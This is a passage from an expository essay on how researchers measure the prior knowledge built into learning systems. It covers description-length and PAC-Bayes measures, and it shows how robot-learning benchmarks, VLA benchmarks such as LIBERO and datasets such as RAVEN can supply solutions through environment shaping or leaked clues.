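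Counting rules, as in the oatmeal table, is much cruder. It assigns 8 bits to every rule, even though "hot bowls are tasty" makes a shorter program than a rule with several exceptions. After the five labels, counting leaves 3 of the 8 bits to find, whichever rule is true. Chollet's generalisation difficulty would be close to zero if all hot bowls were tasty, because the shortest program that fits the five labels would already label the other three bowls correctly. It would be higher if the bright, reeking bowl were an exception. So Chollet's measure has a built-in preference for simplicity, and what counts as simple depends on the programming language.

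Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, shows that these ratios can depend heavily on the description language. If H(S | T) is 1 bit and H(S) is 100 bits, the difficulty is 1/100. In a language where every description is a million bits longer, the ratio becomes 1,000,001/1,000,100, so a task that was almost as easy as possible is now almost as hard as possible. The priors term has the same problem. If a system's initial state cuts the description from 100 bits to 1, its priors are 99% in the first language and about 0.01% in the second. The saving is 99 bits in both, so in this case at least, it is better to report the number of bits than the share.

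Gurevich accepts that fixing the language in advance would help, but no program can compute the length H for every input, or even stay within a fixed distance of it. Compression software can give an upper limit on a length, but the priors term subtracts one length from another, so an estimate made this way could be too high or too low. Gurevich doubts that the mathematics is essential to Chollet's approach but thinks it can still serve as motivation.

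Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, raises a problem that would remain even if everything were computable. One student learns quickly until 90% mastery and then slows down, while another starts slowly but is the faster of the two beyond 90%. Chollet's formula can determine which learns more efficiently because it sets the required skill before counting the help, but the ranking can change with the level chosen. Chen also describes Chollet's definition as assuming unlimited data. This seems a misreading, since Chollet objects that unlimited data hide what a system can do.

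*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that defining intelligence too tightly around one class of abstract puzzle could produce a test that measures only aptitude for those puzzles. This problem is more serious for ARC-AGI, the puzzle benchmarks built on Chollet's framework, than for the idea of lowering a system's score to account for its priors.

### How far the data moved the learner

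Another approach leaves programs out of it and compares the learner's beliefs before and after training. If P is the prior distribution and Q is the final one, their *Kullback–Leibler divergence* is

KL(Q‖P) = the average of log₂(Q(h)/P(h)) over answers h drawn from Q

Five labels cut the unbiased oatmeal learner's 256 rules to eight. Each remaining rule becomes 32 times as probable, so the divergence is log₂ 32, or 5 bits. The learner with half its weight on "hot bowls are tasty" already expected most of those five labels, so its divergence is only 0.96 bits.

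This divergence is the main ingredient of *PAC-Bayes bounds*, which are guarantees about a learner's error on new cases. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, present them as a form of Occam's razor, in which answers that take fewer bits to single out get stronger guarantees. Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds*, use a version with an adjustable setting. With that setting at one half, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

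error on new cases ≤ 2 × training error + 2 × [KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)] / n

Here n is the number of training cases, and the formula uses natural logarithms, so each bit of divergence counts as 0.69.

Suppose three learners each taste 100 bowls chosen at random and settle on the rule "hot bowls are tasty", which fits all 100. With 95% confidence, the bound on the rule's future error rate is 17% for a learner that started with 256 equally likely rules, 7% for one that started with half its weight on the right rule, and 6% for one that never considered any other rule. The bounds differ only because the priors differ, since all three learners use the same rule and so have the same true error rate.

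A good bound is therefore partly evidence about the prior. Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025), in *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?*, prove that most such bounds can give a strong guarantee only if the prior already puts enough weight on answers that do well. A prior with a higher average error can still get a better bound. In their example, with 500 training cases, one prior divides its weight equally between a perfect predictor and one that is wrong half the time. Its average error is 25%, but its bound is 6.2% because training can shift the weight to the perfect predictor. A prior that puts all its weight on a single predictor with a 10% error gets a bound of 15.5%, because training cannot shift the weight to a better one.

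The divergence is harder to interpret for a neural network. Training usually produces a single set of weights, so researchers add random noise around the weights to get a distribution. If the noise has the same standard deviation σ before and after training, the divergence in natural units is the squared distance between the initial and trained weights, divided by 2σ². Halving σ therefore quadruples the divergence, even though training moved the weights no further.

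### When the prior has already learned from the data

The measured amount of learning also depends on when we fix the prior. Suppose the unbiased oatmeal learner tastes three bowls, and we call its beliefs at that point the prior. It has 32 rules left. The next two labels reduce these to eight, a divergence of log₂(32/8), or 2 bits, instead of 5. The other 3 bits also came from the data, but we have counted them as prior knowledge.

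Dziugaite and colleagues deliberately use some of the training data to choose the prior, because this can make PAC-Bayes bounds much tighter. They train a network on the first part of the data and centre the prior on the resulting weights. Then they train on all the data and compute the bound using only the examples that did not go into the prior. The bound is valid because the prior only has to be independent of the data used to compute the bound. The divergence between the prior and the posterior shrinks because the weights from early training already predict much of where the final weights will be.

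In a constructed example with 100 training points, most of the inputs are noise and early points influence the result more than later ones. Even the best possible prior that uses none of the points gives an expected bound on the error rate above 100%, which is useless because error rates cannot exceed 100%. A prior that uses the first 24 points lowers the bound to about 15%, although the learning algorithm and its final classifier are the same in both cases. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, priors fitted this way gave a bound of 11%, compared with 46% for the best earlier result.

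On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Lotfi and colleagues guaranteed an error of at most 16.6% with a prior fitted on part of the data and 58.2% with a prior not fitted to the data. But they got a guarantee about as good as the PAC-Bayes bounds from earlier work by simply testing the fitted prior on the remaining examples. Picard-Weibel and colleagues found the same pattern in published results and concluded that almost no learning happens between a fitted prior and the final network. They consider the method an unduly complicated way to compute a test-set bound.

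That is a strong objection to using these bounds to explain why networks generalise. It also means that a small divergence doesn't show how much a system learned unless we know what went into the prior. *Recursive PAC-Bayes* (2024) points out that the usual bounds depend only on the number of examples left after fitting the prior, so they lose the information about how many were used to fit it. Its method updates the prior in several stages and keeps that information in the final guarantee. Pretrained networks raise the same issue on a larger scale. If a network's weights barely move during training on a new task, it may have needed to learn little about that task, but it could have learned a great deal beforehand.

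### Adding up the learner's surprise

*Prequential* (short for "predictive sequential") code length doesn't use a distribution over weights. For each example, the learner gets the input and assigns a probability to each possible label. It then sees the correct label and updates itself before the next example. If the learner gave the correct label probability p, the code length for that label is log₂(1/p) bits, which is 1 bit at 50%, 0.15 bits at 90%, and 6.6 bits at 1%. The prequential code length is the total over all the examples.

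Adding up the model's log loss on each label before it trains on that label gives a code length, because someone could use the predictions to send the labels to another person. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works. The sender and receiver start with identical copies of the model and the same inputs. The sender encodes each label using the model's current prediction, the receiver decodes it, and both train their copies on that label. At the end, the receiver has all the labels and an identical trained model, though the sender never sent any weights.

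The table below shows how many bits each oatmeal learner needs for the hot, dull, odourless bowl, then for the four cold bowls, then for the other three hot bowls. The last row covers the case where those three are bad.

| Learner | First bowl | Next four | Last three | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 256 rules equally likely | 1.00 | 4.00 | 3.00 | 8.00 |
| Half the weight on "hot" | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
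| Only "hot" or "bright" | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Half the weight on "hot", which is wrong | 0.42 | 0.54 | 8.03 | 8.99 |

The unbiased learner is the weak reference. It pays 8 bits, so the half-weight prior saves 7 when it is right, which matches the earlier count. When it is wrong, the learner pays 6 bits for the sixth bowl alone. (A yes-or-no label can cost far more than one bit if the learner was confident of the opposite.)

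The start of the learning curve shows what the prior can do without data, but not how much it helps the learner to learn quickly. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) treats the first prediction as part of what the learner brings with it, along with its architecture, optimiser and starting weights. In the oatmeal case, the half-weight learner's first label takes 0.42 bits to encode instead of 1, a clear sign of prior knowledge. The two-rule learner's first label takes a full bit, the same as for the learner that knows nothing. The two-rule learner's prior shows up only afterwards, when it makes no more mistakes.

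In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018), Blier and Ollivier encoded the labels of the 60,000 MNIST training images in 4,100 bits, using a network that reached 99.5% accuracy on test images. Guessing uniformly among ten digits takes 3.32 bits per label, or about 199,000 bits in total, so the network needed only 2.1% as many. This saving combines the network's priors with everything it learned from the digits. To isolate the priors, the network has to be compared with a learner that gets the same data instead of with uniform guessing.

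Suppose 1,000 yes-or-no labels take 250 bits to encode with a pretrained network, 600 with the same network started from random weights, and 1,000 by guessing. Pretraining accounts for the 350-bit difference between the two networks. The remaining 400-bit reduction from guessing comes from the architecture and the data together, and separating those would require another reference with a different architecture.

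Donoway and colleagues also measure how much the network absorbed from the labels. Their *excess description length* is

prequential code length − number of examples × the final model's average surprise on new cases

If the pretrained network ends with an average surprise of 0.2 bits, it absorbed 250 − 200 = 50 bits. If the other network ends at 0.3, it absorbed 600 − 300 = 300 bits. On a graph of surprise against examples seen, this is the area between the curve and its final level. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses a similar area to estimate how much information the final model contains, and calls the method crude but convenient when the training log already exists. Completely random labels provide a useful check, because the expected result is then zero however long training lasts.

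The idea that the code length contains the model was only an intuition for years, until *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proved a version of it. The learner's extra surprise, compared with a fixed model, puts an upper limit on the number of bits needed to describe the trained weights. The description uses a code matched to the training procedure, so its length depends on how the network was trained.

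Computing the measure exactly can mean retraining the network after every example, so researchers usually retrain only at intervals. *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL* (2022) tries to reduce this computation with methods for networks that learn continuously. The result also depends on the learning rate and the order of the examples. Donoway and colleagues analyze supervised training and say that reinforcement learning needs further work.

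### What a practitioner can compute now

None of these methods reliably measures what percentage of the answer a large network holds at the start. But anyone who can train and test a system can plot its performance before it gets any data from the task and how quickly it improves afterwards.

To measure how much of the answer the prior already holds, researchers can test the system on new cases before training, then train fresh copies on, say, 10, 100 and 1,000 examples and test each on the same cases. They can then repeat the procedure with a weak reference, such as the same network with random starting weights. It helps to plot average surprise as well as accuracy. If a network's confidence in a correct yes-or-no answer rises from 60% to 95%, its accuracy stays the same but the surprise falls from 0.74 bits to 0.07.

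Some published experiments already include most of what is needed for this measurement. Johannink and colleagues, for example, tested their block-inserting robot with and without the learned correction. The hand-written controller alone never failed when the standing blocks were in their usual positions, so only the trials with turned blocks could show any benefit from learning.

A language model may start with a poor score because it hasn't learned the format that the test requires, even if it has already learned the answers. In that case, it mostly learns the format from the first few examples. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer.

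A steep curve needs checking as well, because the two-rule learner went from chance to perfect after one bowl. A tester can check whether a prior is responsible by removing the structure it relies on. For images, this can mean rearranging the pixels of every picture in the same way, which keeps all the information but separates neighbouring pixels. Lotfi and colleagues found that shuffling pixels made trained networks harder to compress and weakened their guarantees. If a convolutional network learns faster than an ordinary one on normal images but not on shuffled ones, its advantage came from the assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together.

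## Testing robot-learning benchmarks for built-in solutions

Shuffling pixels tests an assumption built into the learner, but in robot learning, much of the prior knowledge is in the training task. The task's designers choose what the robot observes, what its commands do, when an episode ends and where the objects stand, and each choice can supply part of the solution. To find out how much these choices supply, researchers have retrained robots without the designers' help, made robots walk without sensors, and moved objects after training.

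### Removing the designers' help

Park, Margolis and Agrawal (2024), in *Position*, distinguish modelling a task from shaping it. Modelling means reproducing the task in a simulator, including the robot, the objects and their normal positions. *Environment shaping* means changing that simulation so that a learning algorithm can learn the task. For a robot that unloads a dishwasher, putting racks of dishes into the simulator is modelling, and giving the robot a small reward for moving its gripper towards a plate is shaping.

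Engineers usually shape the training environment by trial and error. They train a policy, watch what goes wrong, adjust the environment and train again. Published papers often describe only the finished environment, so readers can't tell how much work went into it.

Reward shaping, including the potential-based kind, is the best-known form, but Park and colleagues describe several others:

| Choice | Unshaped | Shaped |
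|---|---|---|
| Reward | The real objective only | Extra rewards for progress |
| Actions | Raw motor torques | For example, target joint positions that a simple controller turns into torques |
| Observations | Everything in the simulator's state | Selected and rescaled quantities |
| Starting states and goals | One of each | Many, sometimes ordered from easy to hard |
| End of an episode | A time limit | Also when the robot falls or drops the object |

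They tested three tasks from IsaacGymEnvs, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks. AllegroHand is a robot hand that manipulates an object, Humanoid is a two-legged robot that has to move forward, and Anymal is a four-legged robot that follows movement commands. They removed one kind of shaping at a time, trained a new policy and scored it in the fully unshaped environment. Higher rewards are better, but can be compared only within a column.

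| What they removed | AllegroHand | Humanoid | Anymal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 38,777 | 7,554 | −45 |
| Extra rewards | 0 | 5,237 | −2,789 |
| Shaped actions | 21,530 | 67 | −2,499 |
| Shaped observations | 2,114 | 0 | −2,656 |
| Early termination | 0 | 705 | −43 |
| Varied starting states | 0 | 5,735 | −17 |
| Varied goals | 141,155 | n/a | −2,516 |

The policy learned nothing on AllegroHand when the reward was sparse, when episodes did not terminate early, or when they all began from the same state. Most of the explanation for the 38,777 therefore lies in how the task was set up, rather than in the learning algorithm.

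A large drop in performance shows that the algorithm depended on the missing help, but it doesn't measure how much of the answer that help contained. Humanoid's reward fell from 7,554 to 67 when its commands became raw torques, yet the shaped version already used torques and only rescaled them. A few scaling factors contain very little information about how to walk.

Removing the shaping sometimes helped. AllegroHand's reward was nearly four times as high with a single goal, presumably because the unshaped test also had a single goal and the hand could train only on that one. By the same reasoning, Anymal should have improved too, but it did terribly with a single goal. It did slightly better with a single starting state. Park and colleagues write that early termination improved training in all three tasks, but their figures show no benefit for Anymal.

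The different kinds of shaping also interact. When Park and colleagues improved one kind at a time, the search could get stuck at combinations that no single change would improve. They also tried Eureka, which uses a language model to write and revise reward functions. On Anymal, it matched the human designers when it wrote only the reward, only the observations or only the action format, with scores between 0.97 and 0.99. When it wrote the reward and the observations together, its score dropped to 0.20. An algorithm that succeeds without one kind of shaping may therefore still depend heavily on the others.

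Differences in shaping can change which algorithm looks best. Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024), in *Can we hop in general?*, compared two popular versions of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The OpenAI Gym version ends the episode when the robot falls, while the DeepMind version continues but gives no reward while the robot is down. DeepMind's robot also has an extra joint and a different reward formula. Two algorithms that learn a model of their environment, MBPO and ALM, did at least as well as the standard algorithm SAC on the Gym version but earned no reward on the DeepMind version.

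Early termination explains only part of the difference between the two versions. When Voelcker and colleagues switched it off in the Gym version, MBPO struggled, but SAC and ALM did about as well as before. Success in either version is not enough to conclude that an algorithm "can make a robot hop" in general.

### When expert design doesn't help

Jin, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *FARL*, extended this kind of test to systems that automate the shaping. In FARL, a language model proposes observations, rewards, learning algorithms and training settings, then trains policies to see which combinations work. The researchers compared it with Eureka and with LiMEN, which searches over observations and rewards. They tested the systems with and without the rewards and inputs that experts had designed for each task. In the condition without them, the systems still received the goal, the basic observations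 and actions, and a description of every available input.

In DoorKey, an agent in a small grid has to pick up a key, open a door and reach the exit. In Ant, a simulated four-legged robot has to move as far forward as it can.

| System | DoorKey, expert design | DoorKey, none | Ant, expert design | Ant, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARL | 100% | 100% | 281.1 m | 345.8 m |
| Eureka | 92% | 0% | 110.8 m | 94.1 m |
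| LiMEN | 100% | 0% | 144.2 m | 89.9 m |

All three systems solved DoorKey in the first column, but two of them depended on the experts' work. Without that work, Eureka's agent still picked up the key in 88% of episodes and opened the door in 85%, but it never reached the exit.

FARL's Ant did no worse without expert design. Both distances come from policies trained for 10 million steps, though the results with expert design varied a lot between runs. Eureka's Ant policies had only 5 million steps of training, but FARL without expert design had already reached 313.1 m by that point. The experts' own design, with a standard learning algorithm, reached only 81.9 m. Evidently, a good enough search may gain nothing from experts' prior knowledge.

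In a harder task, a simulated hand has to move an object to a target. Even with the expert design, the standard algorithm succeeded only 1% of the time. Eureka and LiMEN never succeeded, while FARL succeeded 97% of the time. In another simulator, Eureka, LiMEN and FARL all learned to open a door without the expert design, so withholding it made no difference in that task.

A design found "without expert design" can still depend on prior knowledge. The language model had probably seen public code for DoorKey and Ant in pretraining, because both are old and popular benchmarks. Jin and colleagues also provided rules for detecting useful intermediate steps, such as picking up the key. FARL's result shows that search can replace some of the experts' help, but the search took a lot of computation. FARL used about 1,900 million training steps to find its Ant design, compared with 425 million for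 Eureka and 900 million for LiMEN.

### Walking without sensors

A simulated walking robot normally receives readings from its joints and body at every step, so it is natural to assume that a successful policy uses them to keep its balance. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, tested this with a *control baseline*, a deliberately handicapped system whose score shows how much is possible without a particular ingredient. Theirs is *open-loop*, meaning that it chooses its movements without looking at the robot's state. Each joint follows a fixed rhythm:

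target angle of joint i = aᵢ sin(θᵢ + φᵢ) + bᵢ

Here aᵢ is the size of the swing, bᵢ is its centre and φᵢ shifts its timing relative to the other joints. The phase θᵢ advances at one speed while the sine is positive and another while it is negative. These two periods roughly correspond to the leg being in the air and on the ground. A search program tries different values, using only the total reward for each episode. Once the search has finished, a computer could calculate the whole sequence of target angles before the robot takes its first step.

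Raffin and colleagues tested this on five standard tasks, with ten runs of each method. SAC and the older algorithm DDPG train neural networks that receive the sensor readings.

| Task | Open-loop | SAC | DDPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,235 | 4,514 | 265 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,400 | 10,538 | 11,267 |
| Hopper | 1,241 | 4,039 | 1,240 |
| Swimmer | 356 | 240 | 25 |
| Walker | 1,508 | 3,192 | 563 |

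Swimmer is the clearest case of a task that doesn't need feedback. A few lines of code can solve it by swinging two joints in sine waves at 0.62 cycles per second, with one shifted by 0.95 of a cycle. The score drops from 356 to −82 if both joints have to move in step, but the robot doesn't need to sense anything to get the timing right. A good Swimmer score is therefore no evidence that a policy reacts to its surroundings.

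On the other four tasks, SAC scored from two to more than four times as high as the open-loop baseline, so the tasks as a whole leave room for a better policy. The baseline is still useful because it shows which scores are unimpressive. For example, DDPG scored lower than the baseline on Ant and Walker, even though its networks received every sensor reading and the baseline used none.

Testers should first run a policy that does nothing, because even open-loop scores need a baseline. Ant's standard reward includes one point per step for not falling over, up to 1,000 points in a full episode. A robot that stood still would earn most of the open-loop score of 1,235, so the rhythm may have contributed much less than the table suggests.

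The baseline also has built-in prior knowledge. Raffin and colleagues chose sine waves because animals walk rhythmically, and set the range of possible frequencies separately for different robots. This is why about a dozen numbers were enough, while the standard algorithm PPO needs about 800 times as many for roughly the same performance. The experiment shows that rhythm is a very good prior for these tasks, but not that learning to walk from scratch is easy.

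The researchers kept some feedback. In simulation, a simple controller still reads each joint's position and speed and calculates the torque needed to move the joint to its target angle. Raffin and colleagues treat this controller as part of the environment because real robots usually come with one. Park and colleagues would count it as shaping. Either view is defensible, but benchmark designers should state which they adopt, because the same policy could fail completely if it had to produce raw torques.

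Relying on sensors could also hurt performance. Adding noise to a single sensor quickly lowered SAC's scores, but when trained with that noise, it learned to ignore the sensor and still did well. Sensor faults had no effect on the open-loop robot, though random pushes disrupted it.

On a real, cat-sized robot with springy joints, SAC's speed fell from 0.81 metres per second in simulation to 0.04 on the hardware. The open-loop gait's fell from 0.55 to 0.36, which was still the fastest walk recorded for that robot. Raffin and colleagues deliberately left out the usual techniques for preparing a policy for real hardware, so this isn't the best that reinforcement learning can do. It does show that SAC's higher simulator score came partly from jerky movements that the real motors couldn't reproduce.

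### Moving the objects

A fixed rhythm of movement is not enough for a robot that has to find a bottle and put it in a basket. Robots for such tasks increasingly use a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. The usual benchmark is LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks with 50 human demonstrations of each. Most papers report results on four groups of ten tasks, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long.

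Zhou, Xu and colleagues point out in *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) that LIBERO's test tasks are almost the same as its training tasks. The instruction, objects, background and goal are identical, and the starting positions differ too little for people to see. A robot could therefore score well by repeating the movements from the demonstrations.

LIBERO-PRO changes one thing at a time: the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself or the surroundings. Zhou and colleagues tested three well-known VLAs (OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5). Models that had scored above 90% on LIBERO scored zero under some of the changes. They did worst when objects were moved or when the instruction named a different target.

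The failures looked like memorised movements. When the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing, the robot still reached for the place where the bottle normally stood and closed its gripper on nothing. It made nearly the same movement when the instruction was "fdsgfdsgsd". π0.5 was a partial exception. It still succeeded in 38% of the Goal tasks after the objects were moved, while OpenVLA and π0 succeeded in none.

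Average scores can hide this problem because repeating a memorised movement still works when only the bottle's colour or the wording of the instruction has changed. *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) reports that OpenVLA averaged 52% over all the LIBERO-PRO tests, although it failed every test with moved objects or changed tasks. *HABILIS Brain 0* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a newer model, which scored 93% with reworded instructions and 72% with altered objects, but only 18% with moved objects and 21% with changed tasks.

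Some of the zeros may be due more to the testing than to the models. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, report that π0.5 averaged about 1% on the changed tasks. Singh and Kanjilal cite a separate evaluation in which it got 26% when it received the instruction stored in the task file, which is still poor but far from total failure. Anyone who changes a benchmark has to check that the robot received the new instruction before concluding that the robot ignored it.

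### Why the robots go to the old place

In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause by recording where the gripper first closed. They tested six VLAs on tasks where the requested object had swapped places with another. Five almost always closed the gripper at the requested object's old position. The sixth, π0.5, usually did the same but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes.

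This result alone doesn't show whether the models were following the scene or the instruction, because both were associated with the old position. In another test, the objects stayed where they were, but the instruction asked for a different one. Three models still went to the place associated with the scene's original task. π0 and two related models, including π0.5, used the instruction only to look up a location, mostly going to where the newly requested object had stood in its own training scenes.

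In π0.5, information from the instruction can reach the robot's actions by first combining with the camera image or by going directly to the action part of the network. Zhang and colleagues blocked each path in turn. Their stricter count excluded cases where the moved object happened to be at another task's training position. By this count, the unmodified model reached the object in 29 of 200 episodes, compared with 0 when the path through the image was blocked and 64 when the direct path was blocked. In the original scenes, the model reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct path blocked, so the ordinary benchmark could not have revealed the problem.

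So π0.5 could locate the moved object to some extent, but it usually relied on a memorised position. When the researchers strengthened the effect of the image path and suppressed the direct one, without retraining, the success rate with moved objects rose from 16.6% to 40.8%. A very low score after a change of scene therefore doesn't prove that a model learned nothing useful. It may have learned both a general skill and a shortcut, and nothing in training favoured the skill.

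The benchmark's design is partly responsible for these shortcuts. In LIBERO's Goal group, the same scene is used with ten different instructions, so a robot needs the instruction to tell which task to do. In the Object group, each target appears with its own set of other objects, so a robot can recognise the task from those objects alone. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced every instruction with a generic one such as "do something". A modified version of π0 still succeeded in 96.2% of the Object tasks, but in only 5.4% of the Goal tasks. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) found that another vision-language-action model followed instructions only when the layout didn't already identify the task.

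Blanking the instruction is thus an easy way to test whether a benchmark needs language. Blank images are harder to interpret. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that success fell almost to zero when they replaced all camera images with black frames. This shows that the models relied on images, but not that the tasks require them, because the models had seen nothing like a black frame in training. A better control would be to replay a recorded demonstration with the cameras off and count how often it succeeds.

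Singh and Kanjilal tried to remove the shortcut from the training data. They rearranged the LIBERO demonstrations so that objects and furniture stood in random positions, and discarded any new demonstration that failed in simulation. They also gave the policy a list of objects and their positions, which a separate vision system extracted from the images. Their model averaged 55% on the tests with moved objects and changed tasks, while the earlier VLAs in their comparison reached at most 11%.

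Shuffling the positions in the object list while leaving the images correct cut success on the Object tasks from 96.5% to 21.5%, so the policy was using the positions. It also succeeded in 86.5% of episodes after the target was moved by 28 cm. These results are much better evidence of how the policy succeeds than the benchmark score alone.

However, the model had more help than the other models. Its vision system learned from the simulator's exact object positions, and its training included so many random layouts that swapping two objects was no longer unusual. Singh and Kanjilal took no layouts from LIBERO-PRO, so they didn't train the model on the test. But LIBERO-PRO is a weaker test of this model than of π0, because this model trained on moved objects. Its weakest result was with altered objects in the Long tasks, and object appearance was the one thing they hadn't varied.

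Help can also come from a second model. In *AgenticRoboRL* (2026), a vision-language-action model (VLA) succeeded in 50.0% of the tests with swapped objects or changed tasks, and a system with a trained language-model planner reached 71.0%. The improvement is useful to anyone who needs a working robot, but it doesn't show that the VLA itself learned to generalise.

### How the 2026 models cope with LIBERO-Plus

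LIBERO-Plus, which Fei and colleagues published in the same month as LIBERO-PRO, covers more kinds of change. Its 10,030 tasks vary the camera position, the robot's starting pose, the instruction, the lighting, the background, the image noise and the layout. Newer models handle these changes much better than 2025 models did, even when trained only on ordinary LIBERO scenes. The newer scores below come from *Leap-VLA* (2026), *SimpleMemVLA* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) and *RoboSeed* (2026).

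| Model | All changes | Changed camera | Changed robot start |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 15.6% | 0.8% | 3.5% |
| π0 | 53.6% | 13.8% | 6.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 69.6% | 56.4% | 31.9% |
| *Leap-VLA* | 69.2% | 77.2% | 68.4% |
| Yin and colleagues | 78.4% | 76.9% | 68.4% |
| *RoboSeed* | 80.0% | 65.7% | 60.8% |

Yin and colleagues' model scored 97.5% on the original LIBERO and the model in *RoboSeed* scored 96.75%, so they lost about 19 and 17 percentage points, respectively. OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, had lost about 27. The remaining losses depend a lot on how severe the change is. *Leap-VLA* scored 80.4% on the easiest of the benchmark's five difficulty levels and 53.3% on the hardest.

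*ZimaBlue* (2026) did better still, scoring 86.7% overall but only 58.1% when the camera moved. Training on LIBERO-Plus scenes raised the camera score to 95.4%. Fei and colleagues found the same effect in 2025, when extra training on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations raised a version of OpenVLA-OFT from 55.6% to 92.8% on changed cameras. Papers should distinguish between the two scores in each pair, because the first measures how well a model copes with an unfamiliar viewpoint and the second measures how well it learned from examples of moved cameras.

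A model that scores 80% on LIBERO-Plus may still rely on memorised positions. The benchmark's layout changes add distracting objects or shift the target, while LIBERO-PRO can put another object exactly where the target used to be. The language changes in LIBERO-Plus are also less demanding than they look, because rewriting the instructions doesn't affect a model that ignores them. When Fei and colleagues asked for a different object in the same scene, the success rates of the models they tested dropped nearly to zero.

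### The hand that solved a Rubik's cube

Sometimes designers openly build part of the solution into a system, and people still disagree about what it learned. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes an OpenAI system in which a human-like robot hand manipulated a cube until it was solved. The control policies and vision networks learned entirely in simulation. An existing program, Kociemba's algorithm, planned the sequence of turns, and the learned policy only carried them out.

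The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that the title and publicity would lead people to believe that a neural network had learned to solve the puzzle. His objection was reasonable, because most people think of solving a Rubik's cube as finding the right turns. A cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, so a hand that turned faces at random would practically never solve it. The planning program supplied all the knowledge of which turns to make.

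In OpenAI's defence, it disclosed that it used the planning program, and the paper's abstract describes the work as a manipulation problem. The abstract names controlling the hand and estimating the cube's state as the difficulties, not planning. Kociemba's algorithm contains no information about friction, slipping fingers or how to turn one face without dropping the cube.

The failures support this defence. OpenAI reported that the hand succeeded 60% of the time on easier scrambles and 20% on the hardest. Since the planning program can solve any valid cube, those percentages mostly measure how well the hand could carry out a long series of turns. They are reasonable evidence that the system learned to manipulate the cube, but not that it learned to solve the puzzle. A title such as "Manipulating a Rubik's cube with a robot hand" would have avoided most of the argument.

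The manipulation also had help during training from a procedure called *automatic domain randomization*, which kept generating more varied and difficult simulated environments. In Park and colleagues' terms, this is environment shaping, even though an algorithm controlled how quickly the environments got harder. Removing the planning program would test whether the system could solve the puzzle, but measuring how much the hand could learn without help would require retraining it without that sequence of environments.

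## Testing datasets and search systems with baselines that cannot learn

Checking datasets and search programs takes less work than retraining a robot hand. Testers can use control baselines, like the robot that walked without sensors. A control may, for example, get no question, no picture, or no way to build on its earlier attempts. It may still learn something, but not the skill being tested. The nonsense instructions in LIBERO-PRO were a test of this kind, and so are experiments that train a model with random rewards.

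### What a control score means

Suppose an AI system scores 90% on a test with four options per question, and a control that sees only the options scores 70%. The control would score 70% if clues in the options led it to the right answer on 60% of the questions and it guessed on the other 40%, getting a quarter of those right. So the options reveal about 60% of the answers, and the system's 90% is weak evidence that it understood the questions.

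Even if a control does well using only clues, the system may have read every question and never noticed those clues. To find out, the tester can score the system on the questions that the control got wrong. If the system still does well, it must be using something besides the control's clues.

If the control scores 25%, it found no clues in the options, but a more capable control might. The score is therefore a minimum for how much the options give away. It also does not measure other kinds of help, such as having seen the test before.

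### How RAVEN gave away its answers

RAVEN, which Chi Zhang and colleagues published in 2019, is a dataset of puzzles modelled on an intelligence test. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of panels with the last one missing. The solver has to work out the rules for the rows, such as "the shapes get larger", and pick the missing panel from eight options.

The program that generated the puzzles made each wrong option by changing one attribute of the right answer. If the right answer is a large, dark pentagon, the options might be:

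| Option | Shape | Size | Shade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | triangle | large | dark |
| 2 | pentagon | small | dark |
| 3 | pentagon | large | light |
| 4 | square | large | dark |
| 5 | pentagon | large | dark |
| 6 | pentagon | medium | dark |
| 7 | hexagon | large | dark |
| 8 | pentagon | large | grey |

Five of the eight options are pentagons, six are large and six are dark. Only option 5 has the most common value in every column, and it is the right answer, so a solver can find it without seeing the grid.

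In 2021 Sheng Hu and colleagues showed that neural networks could also learn to pick the right option from the options alone, a set-up they called context-blind. A standard image network was right on about 72% of puzzles, when chance is 12.5%. CoPINet, a network designed for such puzzles, scored about 94%, slightly more than its 91% with the grid.

Hu's group repaired the dataset by generating the options differently. For their version, I-RAVEN, they start with the right answer and copy it with one attribute changed, such as size. They then copy both panels with a different shade, and all four with a different shape. Each value now appears in exactly four of the eight options, so counting the most common values no longer reveals the answer. The context-blind networks fell to about 12% and 14%. With the grid, CoPINet scored about 46% on I-RAVEN, so it could learn something about the puzzles,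 but much less than its 91% on the original dataset had suggested.

### Labels that depend on two sentences

Researchers had found a similar flaw in language datasets a few years earlier. In *natural-language inference*, a program reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. To build SNLI, a dataset of about 550,000 pairs, researchers showed crowd workers photo captions as premises. For each caption, a worker wrote one hypothesis that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false.

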